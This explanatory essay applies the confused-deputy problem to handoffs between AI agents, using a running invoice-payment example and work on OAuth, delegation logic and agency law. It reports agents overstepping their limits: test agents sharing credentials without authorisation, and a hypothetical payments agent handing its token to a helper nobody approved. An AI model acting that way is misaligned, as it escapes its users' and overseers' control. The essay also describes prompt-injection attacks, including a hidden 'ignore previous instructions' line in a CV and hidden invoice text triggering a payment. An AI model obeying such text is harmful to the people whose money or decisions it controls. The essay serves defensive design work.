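# Authorised and unauthorised handoffs between AI agents, and the confused-deputy problem

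## The confused deputy and how AI agents become one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, sending a message or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. Many systems now combine several agents, one of which splits up a person's request and hands parts of the work to others. Authority, meaning what a program can make happen through the permissions it holds, often moves with the work in these handoffs.

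A handoff between AI agents can go wrong in two ways. The agent now acting may be one that nobody approved, or it may be the expected agent but use its authority for the wrong party. The second problem has been known in computer security since 1988 as the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone leads into using it for a party not entitled to that use. The name comes from a short article about a compiler, and that case makes most of what goes wrong with agents easier to understand.

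### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story, with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Customers started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT, and could add the name of a file to receive optional debugging output.

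Tymshare's staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. The statistics went to a separate file, (SYSX)STAT, whose name the programmers had written into the compiler. To let the compiler write there, the staff marked it with a "home files license", which allowed a program to write any file in its home directory, in this case SYSX.

SYSX also held (SYSX)BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the home files license and opened the file. Tymshare lost its billing data when the debugging output overwrote it. Hardy does not record whether the customer meant any harm, but the file would have been overwritten either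 way.

Hardy went through the obvious repairs and found fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name SYSX, but the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access to that directory might want output there. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would need a change whenever the staff added one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone added the license, and noticing the problem would have required examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile the general rules for opening files kept growing, and they took fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

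Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its license. It was meant to use the license when writing statistics and the customer's authority when writing debugging output. But a request to open a file contained little more than a name, and the compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using, so the operating system allowed the request if either authority sufficed. Hardy became convinced that programs should hold references that carry their own permission, which he and others called capabilities.

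The license was too broad, since the compiler needed one file and received a directory, but narrowing it to (SYSX)STAT would not have fixed the problem. As Hardy pointed out, a customer could still name (SYSX)STAT as his output file and destroy the statistics. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) make the general point in *Capability Myths Demolished* with a simplified version of the story, in which the compiler is allowed to write to the billing file because storing billing data is its job. The compiler has only the access it needs but uses it for the wrong purpose, so an audit that only compared permissions with duties would not detect the problem.

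### Names, permissions and tokens

Work on agents uses a few terms from this older literature. One is "principal", which means a person, organisation or program that can hold authority and bear responsibility for its use. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal in its glossary as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability.

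An access list for a resource, such as a file, specifies which principals may use it and how. A program requests the file by name, and the system checks who is making the request. Miller and colleagues call this authority ambient, because the program exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to doors without keys, which open for the right person. Opening a file on a Unix machine works this way, because the calling program doesn't choose a credential to present.

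A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises a stated use of it. A program that holds one capability from its operator and another from its customer can keep a record of what each is for. With ambient authority there is nothing to attach such a record to. (In writing about AI, "capability" more often means something a model is able to do, which is a separate sense of the word.)

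*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the common standard for delegated access on the web, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. Before OAuth, she would give the printing service her password. The service had to store it and gained far more access than the job required, and she could cut the service off only by changing the password, which cut off every other service using it. Under OAuth, she logs in at an authorization server, which checks who is asking and what the owner has permitted, then issues the printing service an access token. The token is a string that stands for a particular scope (what the holder may do) and a particular lifetime. The printing service presents it to the photo site, which validates it and releases the photos.

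The usual form is the bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that any party in possession of it can use without proving that it holds a cryptographic key, just as anyone with a cloakroom ticket can collect the coat. The recipient therefore learns little from the token about who is presenting it.

The recipient of a request also learns little about why it was made. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary OAuth scope, such as permission to send email, doesn't specify the task, the intended recipient or the chain of parties through which the permission passed. A token can be properly issued and still valid even when the request it accompanies didn't come from anyone entitled to make it.

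### Prompt injection

A language model receives its input as a single piece of text called the prompt. In an agent, the prompt mixes the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as emails, web pages and invoices. Prompt injection is text placed in the prompt that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model follows the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

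The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the input as data so that the database engine cannot interpret it as an instruction, whatever it contains. David C argues that data cannot be marked this way in a language model. A model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, and it processes instructions and data in the same way. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions, label untrusted text or run detectors over it. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but in his view they impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. He therefore proposes treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike the classical kind, which can be fixed.

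He bases this argument on how models work, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. Even if he is too pessimistic, his design advice still applies. He tells developers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the prompt can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at access control. They argue that the damage depends far more on how much authority the agent holds when it goes wrong than on how sophisticated the hidden text is.

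### Alice's invoices

Alice lets an assistant read her invoice folder and pay one supplier, Birch Ltd, at most €500 per payment. The assistant has no connection to the bank, so it hands payments to a payments agent that does. In the least careful version of this design, the payments agent holds a bearer token that the bank accepts for any transfer from Alice's account, and her limits on payee and amount appear only in the assistant's prompt.

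One invoice in the folder contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, to pay €480 to an account unconnected to Birch Ltd. The assistant's model treats the instruction as part of its job and asks the payments agent for the transfer. The payments agent receives a request in the usual form from the assistant it always works with. It sends the order to the bank along with the token. The bank finds the token valid and moves the money.

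This case matches most of Hardy's story. The invoice's author corresponds to the customer. Neither had authority over the thing affected, but the customer got what he asked for by supplying a file name, and the invoice's author did so by supplying an account number. The payments agent corresponds to the compiler, and its token to the compiler's home files license. Both the token and the license were broad permissions granted for a sensible reason. The bank, like the operating system, checked whether the party making the request had permission, but had no information about whose purpose the request served.

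Hardy's example had only one deputy, whereas here the invoice misled the assistant, which then misled the payments agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes this pattern in systems that give retrieval to low-privilege agents and consequential actions to high-privilege ones. An agent fetches untrusted content, summarises it and forwards the summary to an agent with more power. This division prevents the agent that reads strangers' documents from making payments itself, but its summary may drop every sign of where the instruction came from, leaving the payments agent with less to go on than the assistant had.

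A single agent can also accumulate authority without anyone deciding that it should. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, describes an agent program that connects to several tool servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. The program gets file access from one server, database queries from another and the ability to run commands from a third. A hostile sentence in an email can then trigger any of these, because nothing restricts a request that originated in the email to the email tools. The post argues for its own remedy, but its account of the problem does not depend on that remedy.

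### What differs from the compiler

Surapani and colleagues name three differences between the agent and the operating-system case. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. Given the same file name, Hardy's compiler would have done the same thing every time, and a programmer could work out why from the code. The compiler also had fixed purposes and lacked only a way to convey them. A language model with two clearly labelled credentials may still pick the wrong one after reading a persuasive invoice, so better labels help an agent less than they helped a compiler. And since the attacker can try again with different wording, an agent's resistance to one hostile invoice gives limited assurance that it will resist the next.

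Authority in agent systems is also spread across people, the companies that run the agents, the software that holds the credentials, sub-agents, and outside services. At Tymshare, one operating system had access to both the customer's permissions and the compiler's license. In Alice's case, the bank knows about the token, the assistant's operator has the prompt, and perhaps only Alice knows what she meant, so none of them is well placed to notice the mismatch.

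The last difference is that the hostile request arrives inside content, such as a document, an email or the output of a tool. Hardy's customer had to be a user of the system, run the compiler and type the file name himself, whereas the author of the invoice doesn't need an account.

Surapani and colleagues divide an agent system into five layers. From top to bottom, these are the human user, who is the source of legitimate authority; the operator, who deploys the system; the orchestrator, which is the main planning agent; the sub-agents; and the tool endpoints, which include databases, payment services and inboxes. In their example, a user authorises the orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox. The orchestrator has permission to read the inbox, but one message contains untrusted text that requests a side effect, such as a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance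 sub-agent without passing on the restriction to reading. A tool further down then receives a valid credential and carries out the write. The final service can authenticate its caller, but it cannot determine that text from the inbox led the orchestrator to exceed the authority the user had delegated.

The example is hypothetical, as Alice's is. The user in it wanted only summaries, so any payment was out of bounds, and even a crude rule such as "this task may read and never write" would have stopped it. That rule would not work for Alice, because she does want payments. Her agents need permission to move money, and whether a transfer is the right one depends on the details of the order.

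Recent definitions of the confused deputy do not all cover her case. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines R as the set of all pairs of a party and a resource that the party is allowed to access. A confused deputy attack occurs when (user, target) is not in R, (agent, target) is in R, and the agent accesses the target for the user. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent is allowed to open the personnel database but the employee is not, and the agent answers. Hardy's customer fits this definition.

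Alice's case does not fit this definition. She is entitled to pay anyone she likes from her own account, so (user, target) is in R. The party without permission is the invoice's author, who is not a user of the system. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a wider definition that covers her case, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. A rule that an agent must always act with its user's permissions, and never with greater ones of its own, would deal with the salary request. The hidden line in the invoice would remain just as dangerous, because Alice's own permissions are enough to send the €480.

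### The right agent and the wrong payment, the wrong agent and a payment

In Alice's case so far, the payment was wrong, but the payments agent was the one that was supposed to make it. Its identity was genuine and it used its own token, so a log would show the expected name against the transfer.

Now suppose that the folder holds no hidden instruction. Birch Ltd has sent an honest invoice for €420, and that amount is paid to it from Alice's account. But the program that placed the order was not the payments agent. Somebody may have copied the bearer token from a carelessly kept log, or the operator's software may have routed the task to a different agent registered under the same name. The token was valid, so the bank had no reason to object. Alice has paid the right amount to the right company, but a party that nobody approved can now use her account. A silent substitution is a change of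 acting agent that nobody authorised and that those who rely on the agent's identity cannot see.

*Delegation Without Trust* lists the confused deputy separately from token theft and replay. A confused deputy is an agent whose authorisation is used in an unintended way. In token theft and replay, an attacker takes a bearer credential from an agent or tool and uses it from a different context. The list also includes the compromised sub-agent, which falls somewhere between the two because it keeps its approved place in the system while an attacker controls what it does. The more authority it has beyond what its task requires, the more harm it can do.

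The separation matters because a defence against one failure may not stop the other. Even with flawless proof of its identity, the payments agent would still have sent €480 to the wrong account. A check on payee and amount would have blocked that transfer, but it would have allowed the impostor's €420 payment to Birch Ltd and a second payment of €420 the next day. Surapani and colleagues describe the distinction in the standard terms, with authentication establishing who is making a request and authorisation determining whether the request is allowed. One failure can also cause the other. If the line hidden in the invoice had told the assistant to send the job to a different payments agent, the assistant would have been a confused deputy that caused the substitution.

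A change of acting agent is not suspicious in itself either, because the system cannot work without the assistant's ordinary handoff to the payments agent. Alice permitted the assistant to pay Birch Ltd, but she did not say whether it could have another agent make the payment, or whether the bank should be able to tell that agent apart from her.

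## When a change of acting agent is authorised

The bank's records cannot show whether the assistant's handoff to the payments agent was legitimate, because that depends on what Alice permitted and what the assistant passed on.

### Seven conditions

Computer security, the law of agency and recent proposals for AI agents each supply part of a test for such a change. Combined, they give seven conditions:

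1. The outgoing agent held the authority.
2. It had permission to pass that authority on.
3. The grant named the incoming agent, or a class to which it belongs.
4. The authority did not grow on the way.
5. The purpose stayed the same.
6. The grant was still live when the incoming agent acted.
7. Those who rely on the actor's identity could see the change.

Permission to contact an agent does not give authority over what it does. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called SAGA that separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow. The assistant may be allowed to message the payments agent but still have no right to order a €900 transfer, because Alice's limit is €500.

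Total authority can grow even when no single permission does. If Alice had also set a limit of €1,000 a month and two payments agents each received the full allowance, they could spend €2,000 a month between them.

Purpose is the hardest condition to write down. Alice wants to pay what she owes. If an agent sends Birch Ltd €420 for an invoice she has already settled, it stays within her limits on payee and amount but does something she never asked for.

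A grant can also end between the handoff and the payment. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how a program can trade one token for another at an authorization server. The exchange happens once and does not tightly link the two tokens, so revoking the old one does not generally revoke the new one. If Alice withdraws the assistant's permission on Monday, the payments agent may still hold a working token on Tuesday.

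The first six conditions are necessary for legitimacy, while visibility usually only lets others check it. If Alice agrees to let an agent order payments in her name without the bank knowing, her consent authorises the change, but the bank cannot distinguish it from a silent substitution. Visibility becomes necessary when someone's permission depends on it. For instance, the bank's terms may let only registered agents operate an account, and Alice cannot waive those terms because the bank also controls access.

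A grant can make a handoff legitimate without naming the receiving agent individually. It could cover "any payments agent my operator runs", for example, but the bank can check the handoff only if somebody keeps a list of those agents.

### Delegation and impersonation

The token can represent either of two arrangements, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation and delegation, and the choice affects what the bank can see. Under impersonation, the payments agent receives Alice's rights within a defined context, where the bank cannot tell the agent from her. Information about the arrangement may be available elsewhere in the identity system, but this is not required. Under delegation, the payments agent keeps its own identity, and the bank can see that it is acting for Alice, who has passed it some of her rights. A delegation token typically identifies both Alice and the agent.

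Impersonation in this sense is legitimate, and the standard allows a token to be limited in scope and time, or even to a single use. A token that lets its holder pay Birch Ltd €420 once, as Alice, is narrower than many delegated ones. But if the money goes astray, the bank's log shows only that Alice paid it, not which agent acted for her, and the log looks the same if the operator swaps one payments agent for another. Delegation puts the agent's name in the log, though with a bearer token that name appears whoever presents the token.

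Jones and colleagues also warn that if the authorization server does not authenticate the program asking for a new token, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. Authenticating the program also lets the server check whether the program may impersonate Alice or receive a delegation from her. A list of permitted agents would have some effect during this check.

### Quoting someone and acting for them

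Almost thirty years earlier, *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gave a more exact account of acting for somebody. It presents a logic for working out on whose authority a request arriving over a network is made. The basic statement is "A says s", where A is a principal and s is a request or a claim. "A ⇒ B", read as "A speaks for B", means that anything A says can be treated as though B had said it too. For example, an encryption key speaks for its owner.

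Any principal can let another speak for it. In the logic, if A says that B speaks for A (written B ⇒ A), then B does speak for A. Lampson and colleagues justify this rule by pointing out that B could otherwise ask A to repeat each request, with the same effect, provided A is competent and can be reached. They concede that the rule is too powerful in general. If A is a group, for example, any member could admit outsiders. This kind of handoff is close to impersonation, because B's requests now count as A's.

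The notation B|A means "B quoting A". If B|A says s, then B says that A says s. A may not have said it, because B could be mistaken or lying. For example, when an assistant (B) tells the bank that Alice (A) wants to pay €420, the bank so far has only the assistant's claim that she said so.

"B for A" is stronger and means B acting on A's behalf, with A's authorisation. Setting it up takes two statements:

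- A says (B|A ⇒ B for A)
- B|A says (B|A ⇒ B for A)

Alice (A) first declares that when the assistant (B) quotes her, it speaks as "the assistant for Alice", written B|A ⇒ B for A. The assistant then accepts. The logic has an axiom that A and B|A speak for B for A when they make a statement jointly. They have now jointly stated that B|A ⇒ B for A, so B for A has in effect authorised B|A to speak for it, and the handoff rule yields B|A ⇒ B for A. From then on, the bank can treat a request in which the assistant quotes Alice as a request from the assistant for Alice.

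Without Alice's statement, any program could claim to act for her by quoting her. The assistant's statement is also needed because, as Lampson and colleagues explain, a request from B for A is meant to carry a contribution from both parties, so both must consent. In their example, an accounting program on a workstation asks to read a file for a user. The file's access list has an entry for the combination of an approved machine, the accounting program and that user. If the user's grant alone could create the combination, the user could make requests in the program's name and bypass any checks the program was supposed to apply.

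Delegation can repeat. If the assistant (B), acting for Alice (A), grants authority to the payments agent (C) and C accepts, C becomes "C for (B for A)". A bank that lists only "B for A" would refuse C's requests. But the assistant could still forward those requests as its own, which is the same possibility that justified the handoff rule, so a ban on further delegation depends partly on the assistant's good behaviour.

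Lampson and colleagues make a delegation expire after a short time, say 30 minutes, unless B asks A to renew it, so that old grants don't stay in force. However, their logic has no term for purpose, and the €480 order prompted by the hidden line in the invoice would still be authorised, because the assistant would wrongly present it as Alice's request.

### Subagents in law

The law of agency also requires consent from both sides. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, says that agency arises when a principal shows assent to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees. Agents have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants them to act. The hidden line in the invoice came from a stranger,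 so a belief based on it would not give an agent actual authority.

Section 3.15 defines a subagent as someone an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. Apparent authority is authority that a third party reasonably believes the agent has because of something the principal did.

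If the assistant were a person, its authority to hand off the payment would depend on what Alice had led it to believe. If she asked it to pay Birch Ltd knowing that it had no connection to the bank, it could reasonably conclude that she expected someone else to send the money, even if she never mentioned a second agent. This supports a handoff to the operator's usual payments agent, but much less clearly a handoff to an unknown agent found for this payment.

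The analogy with software fails in several places. Agents in law are persons, and in its commentary the American Law Institute treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The assistant cannot compensate Alice, so the operator or some other person has to bear the responsibility that section 3.15 places on the appointing agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given. The tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of the airline's systems and held the airline responsible.

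A court can also consider months later what an agent reasonably believed, while the bank's software has to accept or reject a request within moments, based on what it contains. The law lets a principal ratify an unauthorised act, giving it the same legal effect as if it had been authorised from the start. Alice could ratify a payment, but her approval would not recover a token that had leaked in the meantime. A human subagent is one person, whereas an operator can run a thousand copies of a program on one credential.

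### When an approval arrives second-hand

Suppose Birch Ltd sends an invoice for €900. The assistant asks the payments agent to pay it and adds that Alice has approved the higher amount. This is B|A again in the notation of Lampson and colleagues. The payments agent has only the assistant's report of an approval. Alice may have approved the payment, but the assistant may have misread an email or picked up the claim from the invoice itself.

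Courts treat human agents similarly. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from what the alleged agent does. The alleged principal must have said or done something that led the other party to believe the agent was authorised, and the other party must have had good reason to rely on it.

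Two AI developers have written related rules for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that when an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. It also says that the authority to approve cannot expand as it passes down a chain, and that Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irrevocable. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions by source. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so a claim of approval inside them is only information unless an instruction that does have authority tells the model to act on such text.

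Under Anthropic's rule, much depends on what the relaying agent could have approved itself. Alice has authorised the assistant to pay up to €500, so it can approve an order for €420 itself, and the payments agent doesn't need confirmation from her. The assistant has no authority of its own to approve an order for €900.

Rules of this kind only work if the model follows them, and a model that mistakes an invoice for an instruction may also mistake a report for an approval. Forwarding the signed approval itself is more secure. Anyone can check a public-key signature, but only the key's holder can produce it. Lampson and colleagues note that a forwarded message signed this way gives its next recipient the same assurance of its source as the first recipient had. The signature has to cover the payment details, or the assistant could attach last month's approval to this month's invoice. *Provable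 Authority* (2026) cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol as a system that does this, using signed mandates cryptographically bound to the contents of a transaction.

The payments agent could also ask Alice directly each time. But South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, where people who see too many requests start granting them without checking them properly, so direct questions are best kept for unusual or risky payments.

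### The case for authenticated delegation

South and colleagues want agents to carry this sort of evidence routinely. With what they call authenticated delegation, a third party can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do. Their design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets an identity provider confirm who a user is. One token describes the user and another describes the agent. The user signs a third token, which refers to the other two and can specify the agent's permissions and when they expire. A bank that trusts the identity provider could check all of this before moving Alice's money.

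Much of their argument is that current practice is weak. A spending limit in a prompt holds only while the model follows it, and the service at the other end isn't told about it. In their example, a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with the physician's basic credentials. The portal treats it as a user who can use every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent handles only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the portal had been given the agent's limits, it could have requested that a human review the video. No attacker is involved; the harm occurs because the portal could not distinguish the agent from the physician.

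For handoffs between agents, they propose that the receiving agent turn its instructions into a structured statement of what it may do. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it understands it has read-only access to two columns of a transactions dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves that interpretation. In Alice's case, the payments agent would reply "one payment, Birch Ltd, €420", and a payment to an unknown account would be noticeable before it was made.

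In *Position*, a conference paper making the same case, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) list several substantial objections to it. The system may be too complex for small developers, who would choose something simpler. It could entrench the large identity providers and let them collect more data about what people's agents do. Errors in turning plain language into permissions could make security worse. They reply that even an imperfect system would bring concrete benefits now and give later work something to refine.

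This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about complexity, but it does less to solve the problem of translation. South and colleagues acknowledge that injected text could lead a model to draft permissions wider than the user intended, and that users may miss the error on review. If Alice signs such a draft, the bank will have more reason to trust a permission she never meant to give. South and colleagues leave the question of how reliably models can do the translation to future work.

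### Changing agents in the middle of a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, considers longer chains, in which agents engage other agents and may replace them partway through. An agent might replace another that has become slow, overspent its budget, failed a check or stopped responding. Outside events, such as an outage or a security alert, can also prompt a change.

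Several of their proposals concern who may pass authority to whom. One is the meta-permission, which governs the permissions an agent may grant to others. They reason that an agent can be good at a task but bad at judging whether another agent is competent or trustworthy. Such an agent may need an outside verifier to review the plan and approve the transfer of permissions. For example, Alice's assistant might be allowed to read invoices and order payments but need approval before choosing a new payments agent.

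Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", agreed points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or halt and ask the human principal for a fresh transfer of authority. These are meant to prevent a long chain from leaving nobody accountable. If each agent carries out any request that breaks no obvious rule, a small misunderstanding at the start can also pass all the way down, so they want agents to question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous in context.

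Both options at a firebreak have problems. An agent has no money of its own, so accepting liability means little unless an operator or insurer will pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents post a financial stake before starting work, but that doesn't settle whose money it is. Halting sends the matter back to a person, and Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who receive too many such requests may start approving them without thinking.

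They also acknowledge that verification takes time and computing power, so safety could become a luxury good, and agents competing on price would have a reason to skip verification. They want checks to be compulsory for some types of task, including financial transactions. Existing protocols would also need changes. By their account, the Model Context Protocol gives a caller full use of a tool, with no built-in way to limit the caller to read-only access, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, accepts a task as complete without further verification. They offer their additions to these protocols as illustrations rather than a finished design.

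### Four hard cases

**A retry by another instance.** The payments agent sends an order for €420 and gets no reply, so the software that runs it starts a second instance to try again. If Alice's grant went to the payments agent as a service, it covers both instances, and the change of actor is harmless in itself. The retry may still go beyond the grant's purpose, because the first order may have gone through, and a limit of €500 per payment does not prevent a second €420 payment for the same invoice. *Provable Authority* proposes a credential valid for one execution, which the system issues after reserving the amount against the agent's individual and total limits. The bank can refuse a duplicate if the second instance presents the first one's credential, but if the second instance obtains a new credential, the bank sees two separate orders.

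**Failover.** Suppose the payments agent is down for the afternoon and the assistant turns to one run by another company. The second agent needs a grant that already covers it, because the outage gives it no authority. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agreement that would provide this grant by naming a backup agent and the event that triggers the switch, such as a missed deadline for proving progress. They reserve automatic replacement for work that can be undone, and hold that when an irreversible, high-stakes task fails, the system should stop or call a human.

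The backup could take over reading the invoices straight away, but because a bank transfer is hard to undo, it should send money only after somebody has found out what happened to the first order. Somebody also has to end the first agent's access. Jones and colleagues specify that exchanging a token normally leaves the old one valid, so both agents could pay once the first is running again.

**A model upgrade.** The operator replaces the language model inside the payments agent but keeps the agent's name, keys and token. Lampson and colleagues addressed the equivalent problem for ordinary software. Their system can identify a program by its digest, a short code computed from the program's text that changes when the text does. People grant permissions to programs by name, so a party with authority over the name has to certify that the program with a particular digest may act under it. That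 party can certify each successive version.

On this reasoning, Alice's grant covers the upgrade if she left the choice of version to the operator and the operator approved the new one. If she chose a specific model after trying it out, the replacement is a different actor under the old name. She has some reason to choose a specific model, because a new one may respond differently to the same hostile invoice. However, she would need separate tests to find out whether the model had changed.

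**A subagent is started without permission.** The payments agent starts a helper to look up Birch Ltd's bank details and gives it the token so that it can finish the job. Birch Ltd receives the €420. The payment serves Alice's purpose, falls within her limit and takes place while her grant is live, but nobody allowed the payments agent to appoint helpers or approved this one. The handoff is therefore illegitimate despite the good outcome, as it was when the impostor paid the right supplier with a copied token. If the helper had only formatted the account number, without receiving the token, the payments agent would have transferred no authority and the test would not apply.

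### Deceived agents and agents that overstep

The payments agent started that helper to do Alice's task, though she had not allowed it to and nobody had tricked it. An agent that obeys the hidden line in the invoice has been tricked, which makes it a confused deputy. Handoffs can also go wrong between the agents themselves. In July 2026, AI agents under test shared credentials with one another without authorisation.

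The two faults can produce identical log entries, such as a transfer by a program that nobody approved, but they need different fixes. Marking untrusted text and requiring signed approvals make an agent harder to deceive, but they do little to stop one that oversteps with no hostile text in its input. In that case, the cause may be the agent's training or the way somebody set the task. Limiting the authority itself helps with both faults. If the bank had accepted the token only from the payments agent, the helper could not have used it, whatever the reason for handing it over.

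## Separating the agent's own authority from its caller's

Tying the token to the payments agent would stop a helper from using it, but the payments agent could still use it for the wrong party. So a builder has to decide whose permissions count when an agent acts on someone else's request.

To compare the options, suppose the payments agent's operator runs it for several customers, and the bank lets the agent order transfers from any of their accounts. After each transfer, the agent also enters a fee in the operator's ledger, which customers may not change. It then works for two parties at once, as Hardy's compiler did.

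The table shows how five designs handle four requests. Alice's assistant orders the honest €420 payment to Birch Ltd. Another customer, Carl, asks for his own bill to be paid from Alice's account. The payments agent enters its fee. The hidden line in the invoice leads the assistant to order a €480 payment to a stranger. The payment to Birch Ltd and the fee should go through, and the other two requests should fail.

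| Whose authority counts | €420 to Birch Ltd | Carl's bill, from Alice's account | Fee in the ledger | €480 to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | goes through | goes through | goes through | goes through |
| The caller's | goes through | fails | fails | goes through |
| Both must permit | goes through | fails | fails | goes through |
| Whichever the agent selects | goes through | fails, if the agent selects Carl's | goes through | goes through |
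| A capability sent with the request | goes through | fails | goes through | fails, if the capability pays only Birch Ltd |

### The agent's permissions, the caller's, or both

If the payments agent runs with its own permissions, the bank checks only whether the agent may use Alice's account. It may, so Alice pays Carl's bill. The agent that disclosed everyone's salaries in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* also ran with its own permissions.

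If the agent runs with only the caller's permissions, Carl's order fails because he has no rights over Alice's account. The fee also fails because Alice cannot write to the ledger, and Hardy's compiler could not have recorded its statistics for the same reason. The agent also gains rights it does not need. Alice can close her account, so a program meant only for sending payments could close it too. The €480 payment still goes through, because Alice may pay anyone she likes.

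Requiring both parties to have permission removes the surplus rights, so the agent can no longer close the account. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends this rule to whole chains of agents, limiting the acting agent to the permissions that everyone in the chain shares. It claims that this structurally prevents the confused-deputy problem. The claim holds for Carl's order. But Alice and the payments agent are both allowed to pay strangers, so the rule still permits the €480 payment unless somebody has recorded the assistant's narrower limits where the bank can check them. The fee also requires an exception for work the agent does for its operator. The system must then distinguish that work from work done for the caller, which Hardy's compiler could not do.

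Java and Microsoft's .NET used an earlier form of this rule called stack inspection. The stack is the list of calls still in progress, and before a sensitive action the system checks that all the code on it has permission. *Beyond stack inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) describes a flaw in this method: code that has finished and left the stack can still influence a sensitive action. Agents often work this way. One agent reads the invoice, returns a summary and stops, so neither that agent nor the invoice's author is among the callers when the payment happens. History-based access control also checks the permissions of code that ran earlier. Pistoia and colleagues call it safe, but it can block authorised code just because less trusted code ran first. An assistant under such a rule might be unable to order any payment once it had opened an invoice.

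### Switching hats

Hardy describes a new system call, "switch hats", that Tymshare tried before turning to capabilities. It let the compiler select which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler asked to open (SYSX)BILL under the authority of the customer who had started it, the request would properly fail. The compiler could then switch to its own authority to write the statistics.

This design suits the payments agent better than the earlier ones. The agent selects Carl's authority for Carl's order, which fails, and its own for the fee, which succeeds. But it needs a separate authority for every customer. Tymshare soon needed more than two authorities for some of its programs, and it had other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy reports that it was not obvious how to generalise the design and that the changes affected more than one part of the system.

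The agent also has to choose both an account and the authority for using it, and the two must match. If it pairs Carl's order with Alice's authority, the bank cannot detect the mismatch.

### Naming a file and permitting its use in one act

Hardy took it as a sign of poor design that the compiler needed one mechanism to know which file to write and another to get permission to write it. His remedy combines the two in a capability, a reference to a file that also grants permission to use it. The operator gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wants debugging output supplies one for the output file instead of typing its name. The compiler writes the statistics through the operator's capability and the output through the customer's, and the system needs no further permission check.

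This removes the ambiguity because the compiler never gives the system just a file name and lets it use any permission that fits. A customer without a capability for (SYSX)BILL cannot give the compiler one. For the same reason, customers cannot make the compiler overwrite the statistics file, even though the compiler itself can write to it.

The Habitat Chronicles blog post *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) gives an everyday example. When someone picks a document to edit, the operating system usually gives the word processor the file's name as text, and the word processor passes that text back to open the file. It could pass back any other name, and the system would check only whether the user may open that file. If the system instead opened the chosen file itself and gave the program a handle to it, the user would click on the same things, but the program could damage only that document.

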